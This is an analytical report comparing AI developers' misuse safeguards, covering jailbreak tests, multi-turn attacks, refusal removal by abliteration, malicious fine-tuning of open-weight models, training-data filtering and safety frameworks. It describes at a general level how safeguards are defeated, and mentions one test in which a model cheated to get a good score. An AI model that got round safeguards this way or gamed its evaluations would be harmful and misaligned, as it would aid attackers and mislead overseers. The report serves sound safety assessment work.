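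In biology, the four companies made similar choices, which lowers the chance that one of their models is easy to misuse. In cyber, two companies blocked most of the undisguised requests and two blocked none. A single value of $p$ for each developer would obscure this difference between domains. Adding a fifth company could raise the risk in one domain and leave it unchanged in another.

FAR.AI turned the tests into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a company must deploy reasonable, current defences so that no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques reliably gets a model to help with a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that several developers already use and have described publicly. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't meet it. A model that meets the standard can still be insecure, because the standard doesn't cover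 adaptive attacks, but a company that fails it has left a weakness that its competitors know how to fix.

### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by the time its own experts take to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes tests of two leading models released six months apart, in which the experts tried to get answers to requests about biological misuse. They defeated the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. For the second model they needed a new universal jailbreak and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

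That comparison mixes differences between models with progress over time, and the institute doesn't name the companies. A second pair of models partly avoids the first problem because both are recent, and the experts again needed very different amounts of time to get past their biology safeguards. Basic techniques that anyone can find worked on some of the newest systems, while others took specialists many hours to break.

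The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. These jailbreaks produce answers almost as accurate as those of an equally capable model with no safeguards. This is consistent with FAR.AI's results of zero, because FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance while the institute's experts could keep inventing new ones. Every developer would fail a test of whether anyone could defeat its safeguards, so the difference between companies is how much time, skill and money an attacker needs.

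Seven hours is short compared with the two weeks or more that the novice in Clymer and colleagues' model will spend. But the institute expects novices to need far longer than its experts did, so the safeguard would still stop many of them.

The experts also usually found it much easier to get help from the same model with other kinds of misuse than with biological misuse. The institute says this is because companies build some classifiers for only one subject, and because a subject with few harmless uses is easier to block without annoying legitimate users. Coverage was patchy even within a subject, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

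### Other tests and other rankings

Direct requests, which make no attempt to get past a safeguard, are easier to test on many models. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 questions written by 15 biologists and other specialists with doctorates or equivalent expertise. A model should refuse 398 of the questions when a member of the public asks them and answer the other 144, which are harmless. The share of dangerous questions that each model refused ranged from less than 10 per cent to nearly all.

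Most of the models answered almost all the harmless questions, and every model answered at least 75 per cent. The accompanying paper, *BioTIER* (2026), concludes that a developer can make a model refuse more dangerous requests without making it refuse more biology questions in general. The most cautious models refused somewhat more of the harmless questions, but mostly ones close to the dangerous material.

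The spread of 90 percentage points overstates how much today's leading models differ. The 52 models date back to 2022, and many of those that rarely refused were old or small, so they may be of little use to an attacker.

The results also changed while SecureBio was still preparing them. Within three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing almost 30 per cent more of the dangerous questions, because Google had added a check on its servers. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 started refusing fewer, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A hosted model can become safer or less safe without a new release, so any ranking of developers should include the test date.

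A model can also rank well and still perform poorly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places the model Beam second among 13 models on the dangerous questions, with a score of 64.6 per cent. By that measure, Beam failed to refuse roughly 140 of the 398 questions.

A model could also get full marks on a count of refusals by refusing everything. *RefusalBench* instead scores how well models tell dangerous requests from legitimate ones. Its measure is Youden's $J$, the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of legitimate requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and one that makes no mistakes scores 1. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, but ranked seventh in number of refusals. Nine of the 18 models compared also tended to give cautious but partly helpful answers to ambiguous requests, which a count of refusals can't capture.

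xAI ranks first on one test and last on FAR.AI's. The two tests used different versions of Grok, but they also measured different things. A model can respond appropriately to direct requests even if deceptive prompts easily bypass its safeguards.

Even the number of turns in a conversation can change how models rank. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, first with single prompts and then with attackers who adapted over a conversation. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18 per cent on single prompts to 73 per cent on the longer attacks. Against GPT-5.4 it rose from a few per cent to nearly 25 per cent. Claude models did best on single prompts, but 11 to 16 per cent of the longer attacks succeeded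 against them. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively poorly on single prompts but best on the longer attacks, about 8 per cent of which succeeded.

The highest rate in Cisco's tests, 88 per cent, was against a version of Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Turning reasoning on cut the rate roughly in half. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning level, which usually makes a model harder to break, so both may be easier to break at lower settings than FAR.AI's results suggest. FAR.AI first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level.

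Concordia AI covered more companies. In the third quarter of 2025, it used existing public tests to compare models, some of them open-weight, from 15 developers. On one set of dangerous biology questions, 15 per cent of the models refused more than four fifths of the questions and 35 per cent refused fewer than one fifth. On another set, 40 per cent of the models refused more than four fifths. On chemistry questions, 30 per cent refused more than four fifths and 25 per cent refused fewer than two fifths.

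Concordia AI also ran 31 known jailbreak methods against the models and scored their resistance out of 100. Forty per cent of the models scored above 80 and 20 per cent scored below 60. Only Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models consistently scored above 80. FAR.AI found the same two companies ahead in July 2026, with newer models and different attacks, so their lead is probably not specific to one test.

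The latest comparison covers more than misuse. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on 17 tests that the safety company Gray Swan released in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the least likely to cheat to get a good score on a task, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of cases. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the hardest to hijack with instructions hidden in the material it was reading. Neither test measures whether a model helps its user cause harm, so a company's rank on them is a poor substitute for a misuse test. On misuse, Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological requests weakened under sustained pressure.

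### Whether newer or smaller companies do worse

xAI, founded in 2023, is the youngest of FAR.AI's four companies, and it had the weakest safeguards. But with four companies, the youngest has a one in four chance of coming last even if age makes no difference. The others don't fit the pattern either. Anthropic dates from 2021 and did far better than Google, which is much older and larger.

SecureBio's finding that smaller models refuse less also applies to large companies' small models, and a developer may reserve its best safeguards for certain products. A company whose flagship model has strong safeguards can therefore still offer another model that is easy to misuse, though a smaller model will often be less helpful to an attacker.

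Differences in capability explain little of the spread. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, found in July that the latest flagship models had average capability scores between roughly 38 and 53 per cent, while their security scores ranged from 16 for Grok 4.3 to 93 for Claude Sonnet 5, where higher is better. In August, Claude Fable 5 entered F5's rankings at the top for both security and capability, and Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom for security (F5 Labs, *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, 2026). F5 and Cisco both have a commercial reason to find models insecure, but that doesn't obviously favour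 one developer over another.

The institute attributes most of the difference to the effort a company puts into building and testing its defences. Timm and colleagues likewise attribute the best results to more than a year of work. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI followed with layered defences for its ChatGPT agent that July. If good safeguards take a year to develop, a new company could catch up in capability first and have a powerful, poorly guarded model for some time. New entrants could plausibly weaken protection in this way, but this doesn't explain Google's result, since Google had as much time as the others.

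Testing the idea properly would require following new developers from their first capable model and comparing them with established companies at the same level of capability. None of these comparisons does that. FAR.AI chose four leading companies, which leaves out most newer and smaller ones.

We also can't reliably estimate $p$ from these four companies. Suppose a developer fails if FAR.AI's toolkit can find a universal jailbreak for less than 300 dollars. Two of the four then fail, which is compatible with any $p$ from about 7 to 93 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Even that range assumes the companies are a random sample of all developers, which they aren't.

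The number of rivals cannot explain the differences among the four companies either, because all four were competing in the same market in the same month. Changes over time are slightly more informative. Between 2024 and 2025, while more companies were reaching the frontier, the best safeguards that the UK AI Security Institute tested became much harder to break. This counts against the simplest race models, in which every developer takes fewer precautions as the field grows. But language models were also becoming more dangerous, which gave companies more reason to guard against misuse, and safeguards might have improved faster with fewer competitors.

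An attacker who can try all four models can choose the one that is cheapest to jailbreak, so the attacker's cost depends on which companies are in the market. In FAR.AI's random search, the lowest average cost of a universal jailbreak was 58 dollars, for xAI's model. Without xAI, the lowest cost would have been 278 dollars, and without xAI and Google, it would have been over 14,200 dollars. Adding a fifth company as careful as Anthropic would have left it at 58 dollars.

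## Tests of open-weight models

FAR.AI tested only hosted models, but an attacker who can't get past their safeguards may use an open-weight model instead. Evaluators can test an open-weight model as released by sending it harmful requests and recording which ones it refuses. They can also retrain it to comply and then measure what it can do. Government institutes have mostly tested models as released, while OpenAI tested a retrained version of its own model before releasing the model.

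According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), refusal tests give only a lower bound on how easy an open-weight model is to misuse, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. One method, abliteration, cancels out the pattern in a model's internal calculations that accompanies a refusal. A good result is therefore weak evidence of protection, although a bad result means that an attacker doesn't need to alter the model.

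### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without adding classifiers, since an attacker running the model wouldn't add any. For comparison, it tested GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus with the safeguards that the public encounters.

The first test had 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or bypassing common security defences. CAISI sent them first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

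CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws that evaluators later used to test Kimi K3. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a model may need hundreds of steps to build one. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a safeguard blocked it, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

The results probably differed because only the first set of requests announced a crime. A security researcher and a criminal can ask for the same exploit in the same words, so a model trained to recognise bad intentions has little evidence to tell them apart. An attacker who gets a refusal can leave out the purpose next time. FAR.AI's four hosted models also refused every request that stated a harmful purpose, which suggests that refusing such requests is the easy part of refusal training.

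GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI measured whether the models complied and how detailed their answers were, but not whether the answers were correct, so some of the extra answers may have been useless to an attacker.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, got a more extreme result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks and none of its biology tasks, which covered knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses. The cyber result fits CAISI's if SaferAI's tasks also didn't mention a malicious purpose. The biology result is harder to reconcile with CAISI's, since GLM-5.2 declined some of CAISI's questions, probably because the two groups asked different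 questions. Neither study found a safeguard that would hinder an attacker who words a request carefully.

Refusals hardly slowed AISI down either when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a short cyber task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). AISI got past these refusals by retrying the task a few times. If a model refuses a task half the time at random, the chance that it refuses five times in a row is $0.5^5$, or about 3 per cent. Users of a hosted model could lose their accounts after repeated refusals, but users of a downloaded model don't face that risk.

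GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's tests of resistance to hijacking. CAISI tried to hijack the model with instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none of 31 public attacks succeeded. This resistance protects the model's user from other people, so the user has reason to keep it, whereas an attacker wants to remove misuse safeguards. A developer can therefore make an open-weight model more resistant to hijacking without making it harder to misuse.

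### How capable the unguarded models are

A model that rarely refuses is a concern only if it is capable enough to help with misuse. In late 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber. By July 2026, the leading open-weight models had improved enough that the same tests produced more worrying results.

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before its deadline for releasing the weights. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacking a simulated company network. The weights weren't public yet, so the safeguards can't have failed because somebody had removed them.

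| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited far enough to run any program, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

*Results from UK AISI and CAISI. The US figures are averages for the most capable models, with system safeguards off.*

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 earned 32.2 per cent of the available credit on ExploitBench. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, then earns credit for up to 16 milestones. Early milestones include making the program crash, and the last ones involve taking control of it. Kimi K3 did not reach the final milestone for any flaw.

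Small differences between scores are not very informative. CAISI's own report two weeks earlier gave GLM-5.2 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark. But the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is far too large for such a difference in set-up to explain.

CAISI combines several tests to compare models more generally. It assumes that each model has an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\delta$, and that the model's chance of success is

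$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

It then rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points better succeeds about 91 per cent of the time. On this scale, GLM-5.2's cyber ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K3's position is less certain because it is based only on ExploitBench, while CAISI had results from more tests for the other models.

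UK AISI and CAISI ran the American models with their system safeguards (classifiers and similar checks that operate around a model) switched off, because blocked requests would have hidden what the models could do. The versions on sale have these safeguards on. The table therefore compares the models' abilities and is weak evidence of how much help a member of the public could get from each one.

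For that person, the order may be reversed. If the public version of a leading model blocks every request to build an exploit, they can't use the ability that earned it 76.2 per cent, but anyone can use Kimi K3, which scored 32.2 per cent. In FAR.AI's tests, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers blocked undisguised cyber requests, so the reversal doesn't apply to every American company. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who has the resources to break the stronger safeguards.

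The network attack is a better but imperfect guide to practical danger. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. Kimi K3 finished it in one of ten attempts, while the two best hosted models finished it in six and seven. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it access to the network, but gaining that access is a large part of a real attack.

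Independent testing by the security company Irregular points to a similar limit. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 matched the technical depth of some leading closed models on well-defined tasks but was less reliable. Irregular later found that Kimi K3 was better at keeping track of a long attack and recovering when an approach failed. Both models did sensible work on open-ended research into software flaws, but neither turned it into a confirmed security breach. An unskilled attacker most needs a model to be reliable over a long attack, because they can't step in when it gets stuck.

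On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with cyber skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports his warning but suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit. The two positions are compatible, because Kimi K3 is an older model from a different company and was nowhere near the best available. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the warning because it sells hosted models that compete with open-weight ones, but that doesn't make the warning wrong.

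### Filtering biology and filtering cyber

Filtering the training data is the main safeguard that can still work after a model's weights are released, at least until somebody retrains the model. The method suits biology because a search for specialist terms can find much of the dangerous knowledge. It is harder to apply to cybersecurity, most obviously because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it. A filter that removed everything useful for attacks would also remove a lot of what makes a model good at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

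Another reason is that much of the information an attacker needs comes with the target. The models in ExploitBench receive the vulnerable program and the patch. Comparing the two shows where the flaw is, so leaving documents about that flaw out of the training data would achieve little. Filtered biology models have the same weakness, but detailed biological protocols are harder to get than software patches.

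Retraining is probably also easier in cyber than in biology, where checking whether a procedure works may take weeks in a laboratory. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so a developer can use reinforcement learning, rewarding a model's successes over thousands of attempts. An attacker who wants to restore a filtered cyber skill can therefore generate much of the missing training material automatically, though doing this with a very large model would still take expensive hardware.

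Kimi K3 is some evidence on the other side. It did well on general programming tests but poorly on exploits, so skill at writing software doesn't automatically bring skill at advanced exploitation. One possible explanation, according to The Decoder, is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, which would contain few exploits because Anthropic's classifiers block requests for them. If so, the classifiers unintentionally filtered Kimi K3's training data, and this limited its ability to write exploits fairly well. Moonshot has been accused of training on Claude's answers, but nobody has proved it.

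Moonshot removed cyber material from two stages of training for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The first was mid-training, which comes between learning from general text and the final adjustments. The second was reinforcement learning, where some of the practice tasks involved research into software flaws. Moonshot kept the general programming tasks.

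On Moonshot's own cyber test, the filter doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of two attempts with the filtered model would succeed 96 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for a single attempt with the unfiltered model. This overstates the benefit of trying again, because a model that fails a hard task once will often fail it twice.

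The Indian Express notes that nobody has independently verified this result, and that the filtered model still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot's filter therefore slowed the growth of its models' cyber ability but didn't stop it, which gives defenders somewhat less than one model generation of extra time. The test also didn't include models retrained to be dangerous, so it can't show how long an attacker would need to undo the filter's effect by retraining.

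Moonshot said its aim was not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This commitment is weak because the absolute frontier includes hosted models, which were well ahead of Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot could release the most dangerous open-weight model yet and still meet this commitment. For an attacker who can't get past the safeguards on hosted models, a new model matters if it is better than the ones already available without safeguards. By Moonshot's account, Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on Kimi K3, which had recently been the strongest open-weight model in UK AISI and CAISI's comparison.

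Moonshot and Z.ai, two Chinese companies with similar commercial positions, made opposite choices within a few months of each other. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. An attacker would presumably pick the more useful model, so Moonshot's restraint protects less than it would if Z.ai had also held back.

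### Testing the worst case before release

Because nobody can recall published weights, a developer has to judge before release what other people might do with them. OpenAI tried to do this for gpt-oss by training the model as a capable attacker might, a method it calls malicious fine-tuning. For biology, its researchers gave the model a web browser and used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they let it write and run code while practising on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a prepared system to find hidden text.

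The browser mattered because a model can often look up facts it has never memorised. A test without a browser might have made gpt-oss look safer than it would be in practice.

OpenAI's two main results support different arguments for releasing gpt-oss. The first result is that the retrained model fell short of o3, which was itself below OpenAI's "High" level. If OpenAI set that level in the right place, the retrained model should be too weak to be a serious danger, whatever other companies do. The second result is that gpt-oss added little to existing open-weight models. This supports the argument that its release would add little harm, an argument that depends on which other open-weight models are available.

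CAISI's refusal tests give a lower bound on how easy a model is to misuse, while OpenAI was trying to estimate an upper bound on how dangerous the model could become. OpenAI could only report the capability of the most dangerous version its own researchers made, which can't exceed that of the most dangerous version anyone could make and may be well below it. In August 2025, OpenAI had expertise and computing power that few attackers could match, which is a reason to think the gap was small then. But training methods keep improving, and people can apply new methods to weights they have already downloaded.

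The test is also most useful for fairly weak models. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to publish gpt-oss. If a later model reached the "High" level after retraining, the test would give OpenAI a reason to keep the weights private or to filter the training data and try again, but it wouldn't make the model safer. One company's testing also doesn't stop other developers from publishing models without running the test.

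Z.ai took a more modest precaution with GLM-5.3. On 14 August, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls. Meanwhile, only selected security partners would get tiered access. The journalists Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly delayed releasing weights for safety reasons before.

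Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added protections by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights, and it is easy to undo. The main benefit lasting beyond the two weeks would therefore be the security partners' fixes for whatever flaws they had found in that time.

Because the delay comes before release, Z.ai can still cancel if the partners discover that the model is more dangerous than the company thought. This makes even a short delay valuable, provided that the developer is willing to cancel and that two weeks is long enough to learn something. For comparison, UK AISI and CAISI finished their assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of its launch, but they ran only a small selection of tests.

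### What one release settles

A hosted model can be poorly guarded for a while and then recover. Suppose that each of ten hosted developers has one lapse a year, that each lapse lasts a month and that the lapses come at independent times. At a random moment, the chance that at least one of the ten models is exposed is

$$1-\left(\frac{11}{12}\right)^{10}\approx 58\%$$

If the developers learn to repair their safeguards within a week, this drops to about 18 per cent. Nobody can repair an open-weight model this way, and AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as irreversible.

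A restrictive licence does little to prevent misuse of open weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a licence that *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes as restrictive. The licence may influence a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but someone preparing a cyberattack already plans to break more serious laws.

One open release without lasting safeguards is enough to ensure that a poorly guarded model exists at a given level of capability. Kimi K3 is such a model, and it can help build partial exploits from known flaws and attack small, weakly defended networks. Even if ten more developers reach that level and guard their models perfectly, an attacker who can run Kimi K3 can still use it for these tasks.

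Few people can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters at home, but someone without rare skill could still misuse it cheaply through a company that hosts it. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the licence lets other companies run the model on their own infrastructure. AISI itself reached GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro through providers other than the developers. Some providers may add their own classifiers and account checks, but an attacker needs to find only one that doesn't.

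After one open-weight model reaches a given capability level, later ones can still matter by making misuse cheaper, which can bring that level within reach of many more people. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much.

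A model's capabilities can also increase after release. People can retrain published weights or give the model better tools, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss, and this can give it abilities the developer never measured. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact and without such retraining, so the model's capability scores may understate what a determined group could achieve with it.

An open-weight model that is dangerous in one domain may not be dangerous in another. Most of the 2026 evidence on open-weight models concerns cyber. In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answers more sensitive questions than American models do, but it didn't test whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon. A model with a good biology filter could be dangerous in cyber but fairly harmless in biology, as long as nobody restores the missing knowledge.

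Neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 showed the ability to take full control of a target program on ExploitBench. In July 2026, that ability was still available mainly through companies that could block requests and ban accounts. How long this remains true depends on which developer reaches that level next and whether it publishes the weights. The same question arises each time the leading hosted models advance.

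## Whether safeguards spread through company policies, shared methods and laws

Good safeguards at the leading companies do little to stop a determined attacker if the next developer to reach the same capability doesn't adopt them. Open-weight models have recently taken roughly three to eight months to match closed ones. If safeguards spread that quickly too, new developers would usually have them by the time their models caught up, and each new developer would add less risk than the at-least-one formula suggests. So far, many more developers have promised safeguards than have put working ones in place.

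### Promises and published policies

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The first sixteen included the largest American developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* also lists companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, such as Mistral and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The signatories agreed to assess their models' risks, decide what level of risk would be intolerable and publish a framework explaining how they would stay below it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't stay below that level.

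In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published none, including Mistral and all three Chinese signatories (Z.AI, MiniMax and 01.AI). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen frameworks in October 2025 because they included one from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab.

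Setting a deadline seems to have helped. The signatories had agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first that month. But the commitments were voluntary, and eight signatories missed the deadline without formal penalty.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) extends the evidence to June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine developers.

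| Developer | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published its own framework | Grade for its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Not graded |
| Z.AI | Yes | No | D− |
| Alibaba | No | No | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |
| Moonshot AI | No | None on METR's list | Not graded |
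| Mistral | Yes | No | F |

*Signatures from METR, grades from the Future of Life Institute.*

Of the ten developers near the frontier in 2026, six have published a framework. The four that haven't are all Chinese, and all four have published the weights of capable models. This combination is unfortunate because developers can't correct a poor choice of safeguards after they release a model's weights. Z.AI helped write Concordia AI's framework for open-weight developers, but the Future of Life Institute found no full framework for Z.AI's own models.

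In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies also signed a set of domestic commitments that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as strikingly similar to the Seoul ones. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to look for severe threats. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, DeepSeek didn't join the second round of these commitments.

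### From a policy to a working safeguard

A company that publishes a framework commits only to what is in it. All twelve frameworks that METR compared describe safeguards for released models, but only nine give conditions for stopping a release. Seven include a plan to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. A company that doesn't do this can easily underestimate the danger. Cohere's framework covers malware and child sexual exploitation but doesn't list chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons among its threats.

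*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a rough measure of how well good practices spread. It scored twelve frameworks and found a median of about 18 per cent. A company could reach 54 per cent by adopting the best practices already in use at its peers, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying others. The scores cover only the written frameworks, and a company may do more than it writes down.

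Adopting a safety framework may not give a company's models strong safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists xAI as having put most of its framework into practice, based on xAI's own survey response. Eight months later, xAI's Grok 4.5 was the easiest model to break in FAR.AI's tests. Both could be true if xAI's framework required little. The institute's 2026 review found no procedure at xAI that ties release decisions to whether a model crosses a danger threshold.

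Protections against biological misuse are the best evidence that safeguards can spread quickly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all announced them between May and August 2025, about as fast as capabilities spread. But the evidence behind these announcements varied. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their safeguards worked, while Google DeepMind had said almost nothing about its own. xAI said it had "filters" for biological and chemical weapons, yet its model answered direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin.

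The four companies may have added these safeguards independently, since their models reached worrying levels of biological skill at about the same time and several of their policies required stronger safeguards at that point. The safeguards didn't spread as quickly to other domains. In FAR.AI's tests a year later, Google and xAI still had no comparable screening for cyber requests.

In early 2026, misuse safeguards were improving across the models that Concordia AI monitors, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. But improving safeguards can still fall behind if capabilities improve faster, and by August Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

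### How methods travel between companies

A new developer can learn a lot about safeguard methods from published research instead of inventing its own. Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment, for example, both use an AI system to produce training feedback from written principles. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* reports that such methods have become more common as a cheaper alternative to human feedback. The developer still needs specialists who can judge answers to dangerous requests, and it needs examples of those requests, which established companies have good reason not to publish.

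A developer can also use a classifier built by someone else. Meta has published the Llama Guard classifiers, which any company can run alongside its own model. They could help a firm that hosts open-weight models and has no research team. But a general classifier will probably be weaker on specialist questions about pathogens than one trained for that purpose.

The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to exchange information about jailbreaks and defences privately. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that the companies should reveal how much they use this agreement. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether a weakness found at one company leads to repairs at the others. The agreement also covers only members, so it gives the least help to developers outside the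 Forum, who are the most likely to need it.

Outside researchers could carry warnings between companies, but confidentiality agreements often hinder this. Anthropic and OpenAI pay people who find ways to get CBRN help from their models. Participants must agree not to reveal what they find, and Anthropic's rule applies even to weaknesses it has already fixed. It is unclear whether a researcher may warn another company if a jailbreak also works on its model. Secrecy is useful before a weakness is fixed, because attackers could use a published jailbreak immediately, but it is much less useful afterwards.

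Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI make reporting harder still by excluding jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced detailed instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so both authors have an interest in better reporting channels, but their account of which companies accept reports is easy to check.

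Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from accepting reports of weaknesses, because a company that records a weakness and doesn't fix it creates evidence that a victim could later use in court. Government pressure can encourage companies to accept reports. After the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak, Anthropic opened a reporting programme that requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers warn other affected companies. It also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. Neither the programme nor the scale covers biology or chemistry.

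People who change jobs also take methods with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for instance. But a company has to want to hire people with safety expertise, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Hiring may therefore spread knowledge of how to build safeguards only to companies that have already decided to take safety seriously.

### What slows safeguards down

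A safeguard that works well still blocks some legitimate requests. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier blocks 95 per cent of harmful requests and 0.5 per cent of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and about 5,000 legitimate ones. False alarms outnumber correct blocks whenever misuse is rare and the classifier is not extremely accurate.

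This helps explain why safeguards spread first in biology, where a strict classifier annoys few customers, and more slowly in cybersecurity. A company trying to take customers from the leading developers might hesitate to block computer security requests, as the race models in "How rivalry changes each developer's choices" would predict.

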